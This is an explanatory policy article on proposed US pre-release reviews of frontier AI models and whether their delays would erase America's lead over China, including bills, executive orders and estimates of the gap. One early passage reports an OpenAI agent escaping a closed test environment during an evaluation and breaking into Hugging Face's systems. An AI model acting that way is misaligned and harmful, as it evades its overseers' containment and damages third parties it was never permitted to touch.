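# Would mandatory AI release delays let China catch up? The argument, and the evidence on how far behind Chinese models are

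## What a release delay is, and what it means to be behind

A release delay is the time that a finished artificial intelligence (AI) model waits for review before the public can use it. In the United States, the debate is about pre-release review, in which the government tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at designing biological weapons. Developers currently submit to these tests voluntarily, but several bills in Congress would make them mandatory. Opponents argue that a delay of one or two months would give China the American lead in AI, because they say the best Chinese models are only about that far behind the best American ones.

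The objection compares the length of a release delay with the length of the lead over China. How much a delay sets a developer back depends on when in a model's life it falls. Estimates of how far China is behind the frontier may measure quite different things.

### From training to public release

The AI models in dispute are computer programs whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers run huge quantities of text and other data through the program while an automatic procedure adjusts these numbers, and then train it further on tasks such as answering questions and writing code. Training the largest models takes great numbers of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The processing power used to train and run models is usually called compute, and it is expensive enough that legislators use it to decide which companies a law should cover.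 The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill on emergency shutdowns, would apply only where training cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, with a further test based on revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so last year's frontier model may be unremarkable today.

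Once a model works, the developer's own staff start using it to write software, run experiments and help build its successor, often well before anyone outside sees it. Safety testing goes on at the same time, and things can go wrong at this stage. In July 2026, an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped from a closed test environment during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI software. One of the two models behind the agent was an advanced internal prototype, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A review just before public release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

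After testing, a developer may give limited access to selected outsiders, such as security firms or large customers. Public release follows, usually through a website or a paid connection to the developer's servers. The developer can still change or withdraw the model if it keeps the weights, the model's trained parameters, on its own servers. It can't do so once it has released an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill that would keep Chinese open-weight models off federal devices.

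A government review could come between any two of these stages. A review just before public release delays customers' access and the developer's revenue, but the developer can keep using the model and building the next one. A review before internal use delays research as well. Suppose a developer builds three models in a row, each with the help of the one before, and every review takes 60 days. If reviews come only before public release, the third model reaches the public 60 days late, because work on it never stopped. If they come before internal use, each review delays the start of the next project, and the third model could be 180 days late. Real projects overlap, so the total would probably be lower, but it could still grow with each new model, whereas the delay from reviews before public release would stay at 60 days.

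Some people still want the earlier checks. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". On November 30, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed even earlier checks. His outline for a law includes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. That wait is about as long as a release delay, but it would restrict the developer's research and would not necessarily keep the model from customers.

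### Lag, score gap, and what each country keeps in-house

Lag is the time between an American model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model reaching the same level. A score gap is the difference, in points, between the test scores of the best American and the best Chinese model on a given date.

The lag in months can't be calculated from the score gap alone, because the gap also depends on how fast American models improve. In an invented example, an American model that scores 60 out of 100 on some test goes on sale on March 1, and the first Chinese model to score 60 comes out on September 1. The lag is six months. By September 1 an American company has released a better model that scores 72, so the score gap that day is 12 points. If the better model had scored 84, the gap would have been 24 points, but the lag would still have been six months.

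Those dates are release dates, and developers finish models before they release them. Suppose the American company had its model running in-house on January 1, two months before launching it, and the Chinese company launched its model about two weeks after finishing it.

| A model that scores 60 | American date | Chinese date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer has it in-house | January 1 | August 15 | 7½ months |
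| Public can use it | March 1 | September 1 | 6 months |

The lower row shows the public gap, the lag between the best models each country's developers have released. The upper row shows the internal gap, the lag between the best models they have, released or not. Outsiders can rarely test unreleased models, so the public gap is much easier to estimate.

Adding a 60-day review before public release would move the American launch from March 1 to April 30 and shrink the public gap from six months to four. The internal gap would stay at seven and a half months, provided that the company may use its model during the review. On this simple arithmetic, a two-month delay would eliminate a two-month public gap but leave most of an eight-month one, so the argument depends heavily on the size of the lag. The public gap is the relevant measure for someone who worries about market share, or about whose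 models the rest of the world builds on, while the internal gap is better for someone who fears that China will be first to automate AI research.

The arithmetic leaves out the possibility that the Chinese date moves too. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, so a developer can distil only from a model it can query. A later American launch might therefore slow a Chinese developer that relies on this method. American legislators regard some distillation as hostile. In July 2026 the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bipartisan bill to let AI companies share information about "distillation attacks from foreign adversaries".

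### The order of June 2, 2026

The federal government already has a voluntary framework for early access. President Trump ordered it on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409 (Mintz, *AI Washington Report*, 2026). He had pulled an earlier version on May 21 amid concerns that it could hinder American competitiveness (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*).

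The order directs officials to develop a classified set of benchmarks (standard tests with comparable scores) to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they had 60 days to do this. The order covers models with advanced cyber capability, according to The Washington Times (2026), so a model could be outstanding at biology or mathematics and still fall outside it. The government then asks the developer of a covered model for early access for up to 30 days.

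A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* places those 30 days before the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", which is more exact than the many short accounts that place them before public release. In the sequence above, they fall between testing and limited access. If a company gave the government 30 days and its partners another 14, the public would get the model 44 days after the government did, but the last 14 days would be the company's own choice.

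Giving the government access to a model for 30 days does not have to delay its release by 30 days. A developer that hands over a nearly finished model while still running its own tests might lose a week, or no time at all. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to work out whether their release timelines should allow for the government's access period. This suggests that companies can plan around much of it, though an unexpected delay would be harder to absorb.

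The order doesn't require companies to take part, and it expressly disclaims any intent to set up mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Companies may still find it hard to refuse, because the administration has ways to press its requests. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

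The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, also works through voluntary agreements with developers. Before Trump signed the order, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Most of the bills now in Congress are based on a similar complaint.

### The American AI Security Act

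Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to let the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence and code-breaking service, examine a covered model before its initial release, and give it information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Of all the proposals, this one most closely matches the delay of one or two months that opponents describe.

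If the government does not finish its review within the time the bill prescribes, the developer may deploy the model anyway. A slow or understaffed agency therefore could not delay a release indefinitely.

Two other provisions could lengthen the wait. Deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, and the 60-day limit covers only the agency's review, not the time needed to make those changes. If the NSA took all 60 days and then asked for a fix that needed three weeks, the model would come out 81 days after the review began. Developers would also have to repeat the review after "substantial modifications". They revise their models often, and Commerce Department regulations written under the bill would determine how many of those revisions count. The case against the bill would be much stronger if a company had to wait for a review of every minor update than if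 it had to wait once a year.

Gottheimer does not accept that review and competition conflict. When he announced the bill in September, he said the aim was to "win the race the right way", in a statement quoted in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. He has also said that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The bill has gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee.

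### MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE

Three other proposals would each build a larger system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, which appeared on December 4 in Transformer, a weekly publication on AI policy. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. They differ in other ways, which the table shows alongside the order and the Gottheimer bill.

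| Measure | Who tests | Who can stop a release | How long a model might wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of June 2 | Federal government, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under the order itself | Up to 30 days of access |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Government, through NSA recommendations | 30 days, extendable by 30, plus any repairs |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government, by refusing approval | Until approval |
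| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Government, if it finds a model dangerous | No set period; no general licence |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | No set period; tests also precede internal use |

Senator Adam Schiff of California announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a release reprinted by Targeted News Service. The act is a licensing law under which no advanced model could be released without approval. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, but the administration's order rules out licensing.

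Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on July 23. That version, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), defines an assessment as a review by a licensed independent organisation of whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance practices and risk monitoring are adequate. Such a review examines how a company is run, and could happen on a regular schedule without delaying any particular launch. Trahan's revision keeps the independent organisations. It is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards, so it seems the least likely to cause a routine delay.

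The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or what goes into developing them, and require specified levels of human oversight. Those powers go well beyond a release delay. In the terms of the invented example, they could shorten the internal gap, which a wait before public release does not affect. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would be the middle of 2028 if Congress passed the draft in January 2027.

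Hashim and colleagues give no waiting time in days for any of the three. The familiar figure of one or two months describes the Gottheimer bill and, at the lower end, the June order, so it can't be assumed to apply to the others. Under a licensing law with no deadline, the wait would depend largely on how many qualified testers there are and how quickly they work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about another proposed framework, under which CAISI would need the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. It adds that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from nothing, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover. Evaluators based inside a company, as the SAFE draft proposes, might be faster still because they would know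 the model before it was finished. But the testing itself may become slower. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

Other proposals would leave the final decision to a court. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let the company challenge the decision before a federal judge (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarising a Reuters report). They had not yet published a text. Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. According to CNA, it would require the Commerce Department to ask a judge to halt a model, and only where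 there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Most models would presumably fall well below that threshold, so the blocking power would not delay their release.

### Where the proposals stand in early December 2026

None of these bills is law. The July version of FRONTIER went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan published an outline of her revision on November 19, but the bill text was still not out a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, so the SAFE draft is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

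The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. The next Congress will be friendlier to them, because Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both figures are short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a presidential veto, and AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry and prefers that it police itself. In September he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord that relies on voluntary steps such as internal and external safety auditors. The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire the external auditors.

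## The argument that a delay would cost the lead

Opponents of mandatory review usually put their case about China in a sentence or two. The fear behind it, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, is that if the United States slowed down and China did not, an authoritarian government could build the most powerful technology in history. In its strongest form, the argument against a release delay has four premises:

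- The American lead over China is short.
- A release delay uses up that lead day for day.
- Chinese developers keep advancing at their own speed in the meantime.
- Losing the lead would do serious harm.

The argument depends on four assumptions. The American lead must be short, because a long one could absorb a two-month wait. The delay must slow development as well as release, because if developers kept building during the wait, only their customers would fall behind. Chinese progress must continue when American releases slow, because even a short lead could survive if both slowed together. Finally, losing the lead must do serious harm, or the delay would not matter much.

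Each premise can also be partly true. If every day of waiting shortened the lead by half a day, a 60-day review would shorten it by 30 days, which opponents might still think is too much.

### What evidence would support the premises

To find out whether the lead is short, researchers need to know when American and Chinese models reached the same level, preferably on tests that no developer could prepare for. Those dates are much easier to find for publicly released models than for internal ones.

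The best evidence on whether each day of delay takes a day off the lead comes from releases that companies have already held back. If the developer's next model also came out late, the delay probably slowed its research as well as its sales. The length of a delay also depends on how many models are waiting to be tested. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who has pointed to a recent three-month period in which six models came out. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that CAISI has the resources to review so many. Suppose six models arrived 15 days apart and the testers could handle only one at a time, with each test taking 30 days. The sixth model's test would end 105 days after the model arrived. A deadline like the one in the Gottheimer bill would prevent such a backlog from holding up releases, but some models would be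 released without a complete test.

One premise of the argument is that Chinese developers would keep their pace during an American delay. That depends on how much they gain from American models, published methods and chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the premise as a common intuition and disputes it, partly because a later American release gives Chinese developers less to learn from.

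The argument tends to leave out China's own release reviews. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) reports that since 2023, Beijing has required public-facing generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and register with the government before they launch. A fair comparison would include the time Chinese companies spend waiting for their own regulators.

The premise that losing the lead would be harmful is the hardest to test. Evidence for it would have to show what a country could do with a somewhat better model for a few months, and opponents of review have several quite different harms in mind.

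### What losing the lead would mean

The military version of the premise is that better AI wins wars. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that the United States, Israel, Russia and Ukraine have already used AI in targeted military operations or built it into their command systems. Representative Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE draft, told a conference in May that he worried about rules that bind only one side. He expects Chinese weapons to win every time if only American weapons need a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the decision to kill.

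Beyer was talking about limits on how armed forces use AI, not about release delays. The Pentagon could use a model while the public waits, and under the June order the government gets access before anyone else outside the company. The military version of the argument therefore depends mostly on the internal gap and on how quickly each country's armed forces adopt what its companies build.

The size of the advantage is also in dispute. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. One answer is that a small advantage could grow. If AI begins to speed up its own development, the country that is ahead then could pull further away, and a lead of a few months would matter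 a great deal. President Trump seems to have something like this in mind when he says that "whoever wins AI wins", a remark that Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, takes from Reuters. The possibility of a growing lead is a serious reason to worry about any review that slows research.

The commercial version of the argument concerns jobs, revenue and customers. Trump made this case in May when he said that AI was "bringing in a lot of jobs", according to The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*. A release delay does direct commercial damage, but the lost business may not go to China. A customer who has to wait 60 days for one American company's new model may use another American model, or the same company's older one. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours.

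Open-weight models are an exception. Roughly 70% of the models on Hugging Face that people have adapted from someone else's now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Chinese developers gained this share while American models scored better, so these users presumably care about cost and control as well as capability. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, concludes in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that the US leads for tasks that need the most capable model, while China leads for tasks that need a capable model the user can run without the developer's permission. A review of closed American models would do little to change China's lead in open-weight models.

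The standard-setting version of the argument is that the leading countries write the rules for everyone else. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the norms that govern it. The relevant evidence would be which countries adopt whose models, technical standards and laws. These change over years, so a single 60-day delay seems unlikely to decide them, though a permanent loss of the lead might. A government with experience testing frontier models might also have more influence over the rules, since other countries could copy its tests.

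### The order that Trump withdrew on May 21

The argument about China has already held up one review scheme for 12 days. In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. The main reason was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company had declined to release it to the public. Trump's supporters were divided. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in the MAGA movement urged the president to make testing mandatory, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Industry officials wanted to cut the window from 90 days to 14.

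*Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, a Politico report by Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), describes that request. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March and still advised the president. Officials briefed him on the order that week and believed he would support it. He began to raise objections on Wednesday night, May 20, and called Trump on Thursday morning without telling the White House staff. He told the president that companies were already cooperating, and that reviews before release would slow innovation and harm the United States in its race with China.

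The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin, when some invited executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. According to The Washington Post's report, reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), he also said the order "could have been a blocker".

Sacks probably caused the postponement, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the heads of SpaceX and Meta, may have helped make sure that the draft did not come back unchanged. Many accounts give all three men an equal share in the decision. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, for example, places all their calls between Wednesday evening and Thursday morning. The Post's more detailed account puts the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had announced the postponement. *Who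 killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Musk said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and that Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg. The Post adds that Trump told his staff after these calls that the order could not move forward.

Concern about China may not have been the only motive. Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because several chief executives could not attend at short notice, and one source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". OpenAI broadly supported the order, though it had as much to lose from a release delay as almost anyone.

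### The withdrawn review was voluntary

Some reports describe the 90-day review as compulsory. The law firm Steptoe writes in *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* that the earlier version "reportedly" contained a mandatory 90-day review period. Quartz (2026) reported that developers "would be required" to give officials access before release.

The draft, which Politico obtained and published, contradicts them. Cai (2026), in *Trump's unsigned AI executive order*, quotes a clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to PPC Land's close reading, *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026), developers could choose to provide access for up to 90 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. Steptoe's account also places the cancelled signing in early May, so it is not very reliable on this episode.

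The confusion may come from earlier plans. In early May, The New York Times reported that the White House was considering a review by several agencies, which Loesel took to mean that a release would effectively need the government's approval. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines before companies can sell them. By the time of the May draft, the White House had dropped the idea of making the review mandatory.

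The order that Trump signed on June 2 was almost the same document. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* identifies one significant change, the cut from 90 days to 30. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said that Sacks secured the shorter window and kept the scheme voluntary when others were pushing to make it mandatory. The draft would not have required any company to wait 90 days, so the episode is poor evidence about how a mandatory delay would affect the US lead. It does show that the argument about China can be enough to defeat even a voluntary scheme.

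### Sacks's case against approval regimes

Sacks opposed a voluntary scheme mainly because he thought it might not stay voluntary. According to the Post, he and others in the industry warned that companies would in practice need government approval before releasing a model. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) calls this a fear of a de facto licensing regime. Sacks also feared that a later administration would make the scheme compulsory by law, and pointed to the stricter rules President Biden had introduced.

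White House officials replied that the order would not bind future administrations. That is true, but the worry remains because the clause against licensing would not bind them either. The law firm Linklaters gives its clients a similar warning in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*: "Voluntary today does not mean voluntary forever." But a future president could set up a review scheme without an earlier order to build on, so withdrawing the draft gave the industry little protection.

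Frazier and Rozenshtein agree that a voluntary programme can become the template for a mandatory one, and that a 90-day window has real drawbacks. They still think the window is worthwhile because of the cyber threat. They expect that without a formal process, the government will get access through back channels, on terms that officials invent case by case, and may overreact after the first serious attack. The suspension that the administration forced on Anthropic in June fits both sides' accounts. It suggests that companies can't always refuse the government, as Sacks feared, and that a president can force a delay without a licensing law.

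Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, cites China as an example of how a light requirement can grow. Beijing began in 2022 by asking internet platforms to register their algorithms, extended the system to generative AI, and then started to withhold approval until regulators were satisfied with a model's safety and its politics. He argues that an American agency able to keep a company from earning revenue on a model could likewise demand changes to what the model tells its users. Loesel would prefer that companies voluntarily share new models with CAISI for testing a few weeks before release. That would take about as long as the June order allows, so he objects more to the government's power to refuse a release than to the lost time.

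Sacks made the argument about time most directly on June 8, six days after Trump signed the order. He said on the television programme *Kudlow* that an "FDA for AI" could make the United States lose the race because it was only six to nine months ahead. "So really, every month counts," he said, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

By Sacks's own figures, though, one review would not erase the lead. Even if each day of delay shortened the lead by a day, a 30-day wait would use up between a ninth and a sixth of it, and a 60-day wait would leave four to seven months. The lead would disappear only if delays added up from one model to the next, or if an approval process had no deadline. His figures therefore support short, predictable reviews better than they support having no review at all. An opponent of reviews who believes the lead is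 only 30 to 60 days has a much stronger argument.

Sacks also objected that reviews would slow the small updates that companies constantly make to their models. Officials answered that the order would not delay minor updates. That answer was reasonable for a voluntary scheme, but it is less convincing for the Gottheimer bill, which would require some repeat reviews.

By September Sacks's emphasis had changed. After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower progress, he told them to go ahead and slow down on their own, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He opposed an exemption from competition law that would let them coordinate, and an approval process that would replace product liability, under which companies pay for the damage their defective products cause. This is hard to reconcile with "every month counts", because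 a voluntary slowdown by the two leading American developers would give China as much time as an equal delay required by law. His deeper objection seems to be to the government making the decision.

Liability, which he prefers, has its own weakness, because courts award damages only after the harm, and a large enough cyberattack could cost more than the developer can pay. Supporters can answer that the prospect of a lawsuit makes companies careful beforehand, without making them wait for permission to release a model.

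### Whether voluntary testing is enough

Critics of mandatory review often say the existing tests are enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, and several other developers agreed to do so in May 2026, according to Loesel. Sacks said that month that government approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already withholding models like Mythos from the public.

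Gottheimer answers that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances. Testing whether a model could help design a nuclear or biological weapon may require classified knowledge. This is a good argument against leaving the testing to private firms, but a weaker one against relying on CAISI, which is already part of the government. The problem with CAISI is that a company can decline to take part in its testing, or take part and ignore the results.

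Voluntary testing puts the companies that take part at a disadvantage because, as Frazier and Rozenshtein point out, they ship later than those that don't. A mandatory rule would remove that disadvantage among American companies, though not between them and Chinese ones. Opponents can reply that the leading companies already cooperate, so compulsion would add bureaucracy without adding much safety. But a 30-day test takes just as long when it is voluntary, and it gives Chinese companies the same time to catch up. Anyone who recommends voluntary testing as the alternative has therefore accepted a wait of a few weeks, at least for the companies that volunteer.

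### How large a lead would be enough

Dario Amodei accepts much of the opponents' reasoning about China but reaches a different conclusion. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on safety can keep up. But if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead, he writes, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, so that democracies can slow down for longer without being overtaken.

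How quickly American developers would lose their lead depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries have been moving at the same speed. If American developers then took 15 months to do work that used to take them 12, they would lose three months of their lead every 15 months, and China would draw level after two and a half years. A single 60-day pause in all research would shorten the lead by two months, with no further loss.

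Amodei's limit applies less clearly to a review before public release, which ChinaTalk's article does not count as slowing the frontier. It applies more directly to his own November proposal for a wait before a powerful model may help develop its successor. Even there, some researchers think he measures the American advantage in the wrong unit. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, which a slowdown would leave in place. He also considers how this could fail, for instance if China pooled its computing power or American export controls broke down.

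In December, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, raised a more basic problem in the newsletter ChinaTalk. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States should first get further ahead and could then be more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that in practice the answer is always "the larger, the better". Opponents of regulation can use an argument with no stopping point to defeat any rule at any time, and she expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

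Qian argues that the fear doesn't depend much on measurements of the lead, because people who hear that Chinese models are behind will point to some other Chinese strength, such as talent or electricity. She finds most of these claims weak. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips needed to use the extra power for AI.

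The argument's history partly supports her. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies have used the rivalry with China to oppose regulation. It reports that Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2026, Trump and Sacks drew the same conclusion from different estimates of the lead. On May 21, Trump called the American lead "very substantial" and gave it as a reason not to sign the order. Less than three weeks later, Sacks said the lead was short and gave that as a reason not to regulate.

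Still, the argument has some force even without a threshold. If each month of lead is worth something, losing one does some harm, however long the lead is. Both opponents and supporters of review have to weigh that loss against the benefit of the tests. Qian's objection rules out treating any loss of time as decisive. Opponents could answer her by naming a lead at which they would accept a 30-day review. Amodei's rule comes closest to doing so, since it implies that a six-month lead leaves room for a two-month wait.

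## The 30 to 60 day claim and other stated figures

The origin of the claim that Chinese models are 30 to 60 days behind American ones is unclear. No named official, executive or researcher appears to have published the figure, though someone may have used it on a podcast or in a long hearing. Without the original wording, nobody can check which models the claim compares, whether it covers unreleased models, or what evidence supports it.

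The 30 to 60 day figure does appear in the debate, but as the length of the review in the American AI Security Act. People who repeat the warning that such a wait would erase the lead could easily end up describing the lead itself as 30 to 60 days long.

The claim may also come from the launch of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on July 16, 2026. The online commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that K3 came out 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5 and 49 days after the same company's Opus 4.8. But it also came out 7 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the count depends on which American model one picks. The time between two launches equals the lag only if the later model matches the earlier one and no older American model had already reached that level. If K3 had only matched an American model from mid-January, its lag would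 have been six months, however recently Fable 5 had come out. Both explanations are guesses, since no known version of the claim mentions either the bill or these launches.

Such a short lag probably sounded most believable in July. American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of 6 to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), whose headline implies a lag of zero. Around the same time, Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told NDTV in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* that "soon there won't be a gap at all". That was a forecast, and he estimated that the gap was still four months.

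### Figures from officials, executives and analysts

Two years earlier, people in the industry had estimated a much longer lag. In February 2024, more than a dozen insiders and engineers said China was at least a year behind in generative AI and might be falling further back, according to OODA Loop's *China’s Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist* (2024). Jenny Xiao, a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital, estimated two to three years. She explained that the models Chinese companies built from scratch "aren't very good", so many companies adapted Western ones.

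By May 2025 the estimated gap had fallen to three to six months, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025). Recorded Future sells intelligence about security threats, so it has some commercial interest in portraying rivals as close, but it thought China was unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States by 2030.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, used the same range a month later. "Maybe they're three to six months," he told an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington, according to TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*. He may have taken the number from Recorded Future or a briefing, but he didn't name a source or say whether he meant released models. In June 2026 he told Fox Business six to nine months, again without stating a basis.

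If both of Sacks's figures were right, the American lead grew by about three months in a year, but his advice on regulation stayed the same. On July 17, 2026, the day after Kimi K3 came out, he called it "concerning" that a Chinese model had taken first place in a coding ranking, and again argued for a hands-off approach, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Sacks invests in AI companies, which would bear the cost of stricter rules, so his figures are weak evidence on their own, though both are within the range other people were giving.

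Jensen Huang has a more direct interest. He runs Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers want, and he would like to sell more of them in China. In November 2025 he said that China would win the AI race, and blamed export restrictions, among other things. He then corrected himself and said China was "nanoseconds behind" (Nolan, 2025, *Is China about to win the AI race?*). This is a figure of speech, but it has the same rhetorical use as a short lag, because refusing to sell China the best American chips may seem pointless if it has almost caught up without them.

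Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab, DeepMind, gave a vaguer and probably more careful estimate. In early 2026 he said on a podcast that Chinese models might be "only a matter of months behind", according to Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models*. He said Chinese developers had shown they could come very close to the frontier but had not yet invented anything comparable to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Google competes with these developers, so it suits him to say that they follow others' ideas. People repeating his estimate could also turn "a matter of months" into "a month or two", though nothing shows that this happened.

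Two witnesses gave Congress written estimates in April 2026, at a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, wrote that China's frontier capabilities "are generally considered to be about seven months behind". That matches the average that the research group Epoch AI calculates from released models. His testimony was about Chinese companies stealing American AI, and a seven-month lag suited that argument because it is short enough to be worrying but still means American companies have technology worth stealing. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy and had no obvious commercial interest in the answer, put the lag at "several months or more". He cited industry benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and long multi-step tasks, so his estimate refers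 to models that outsiders can test.

President Trump usually describes a bigger lead. In January 2026 he said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". The experts PolitiFact consulted for *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI* thought China was just months behind. The fact-check also quoted Sacks's estimate of three to six months, which was seven months old by then. When several people repeat a figure like this, they aren't adding independent estimates.

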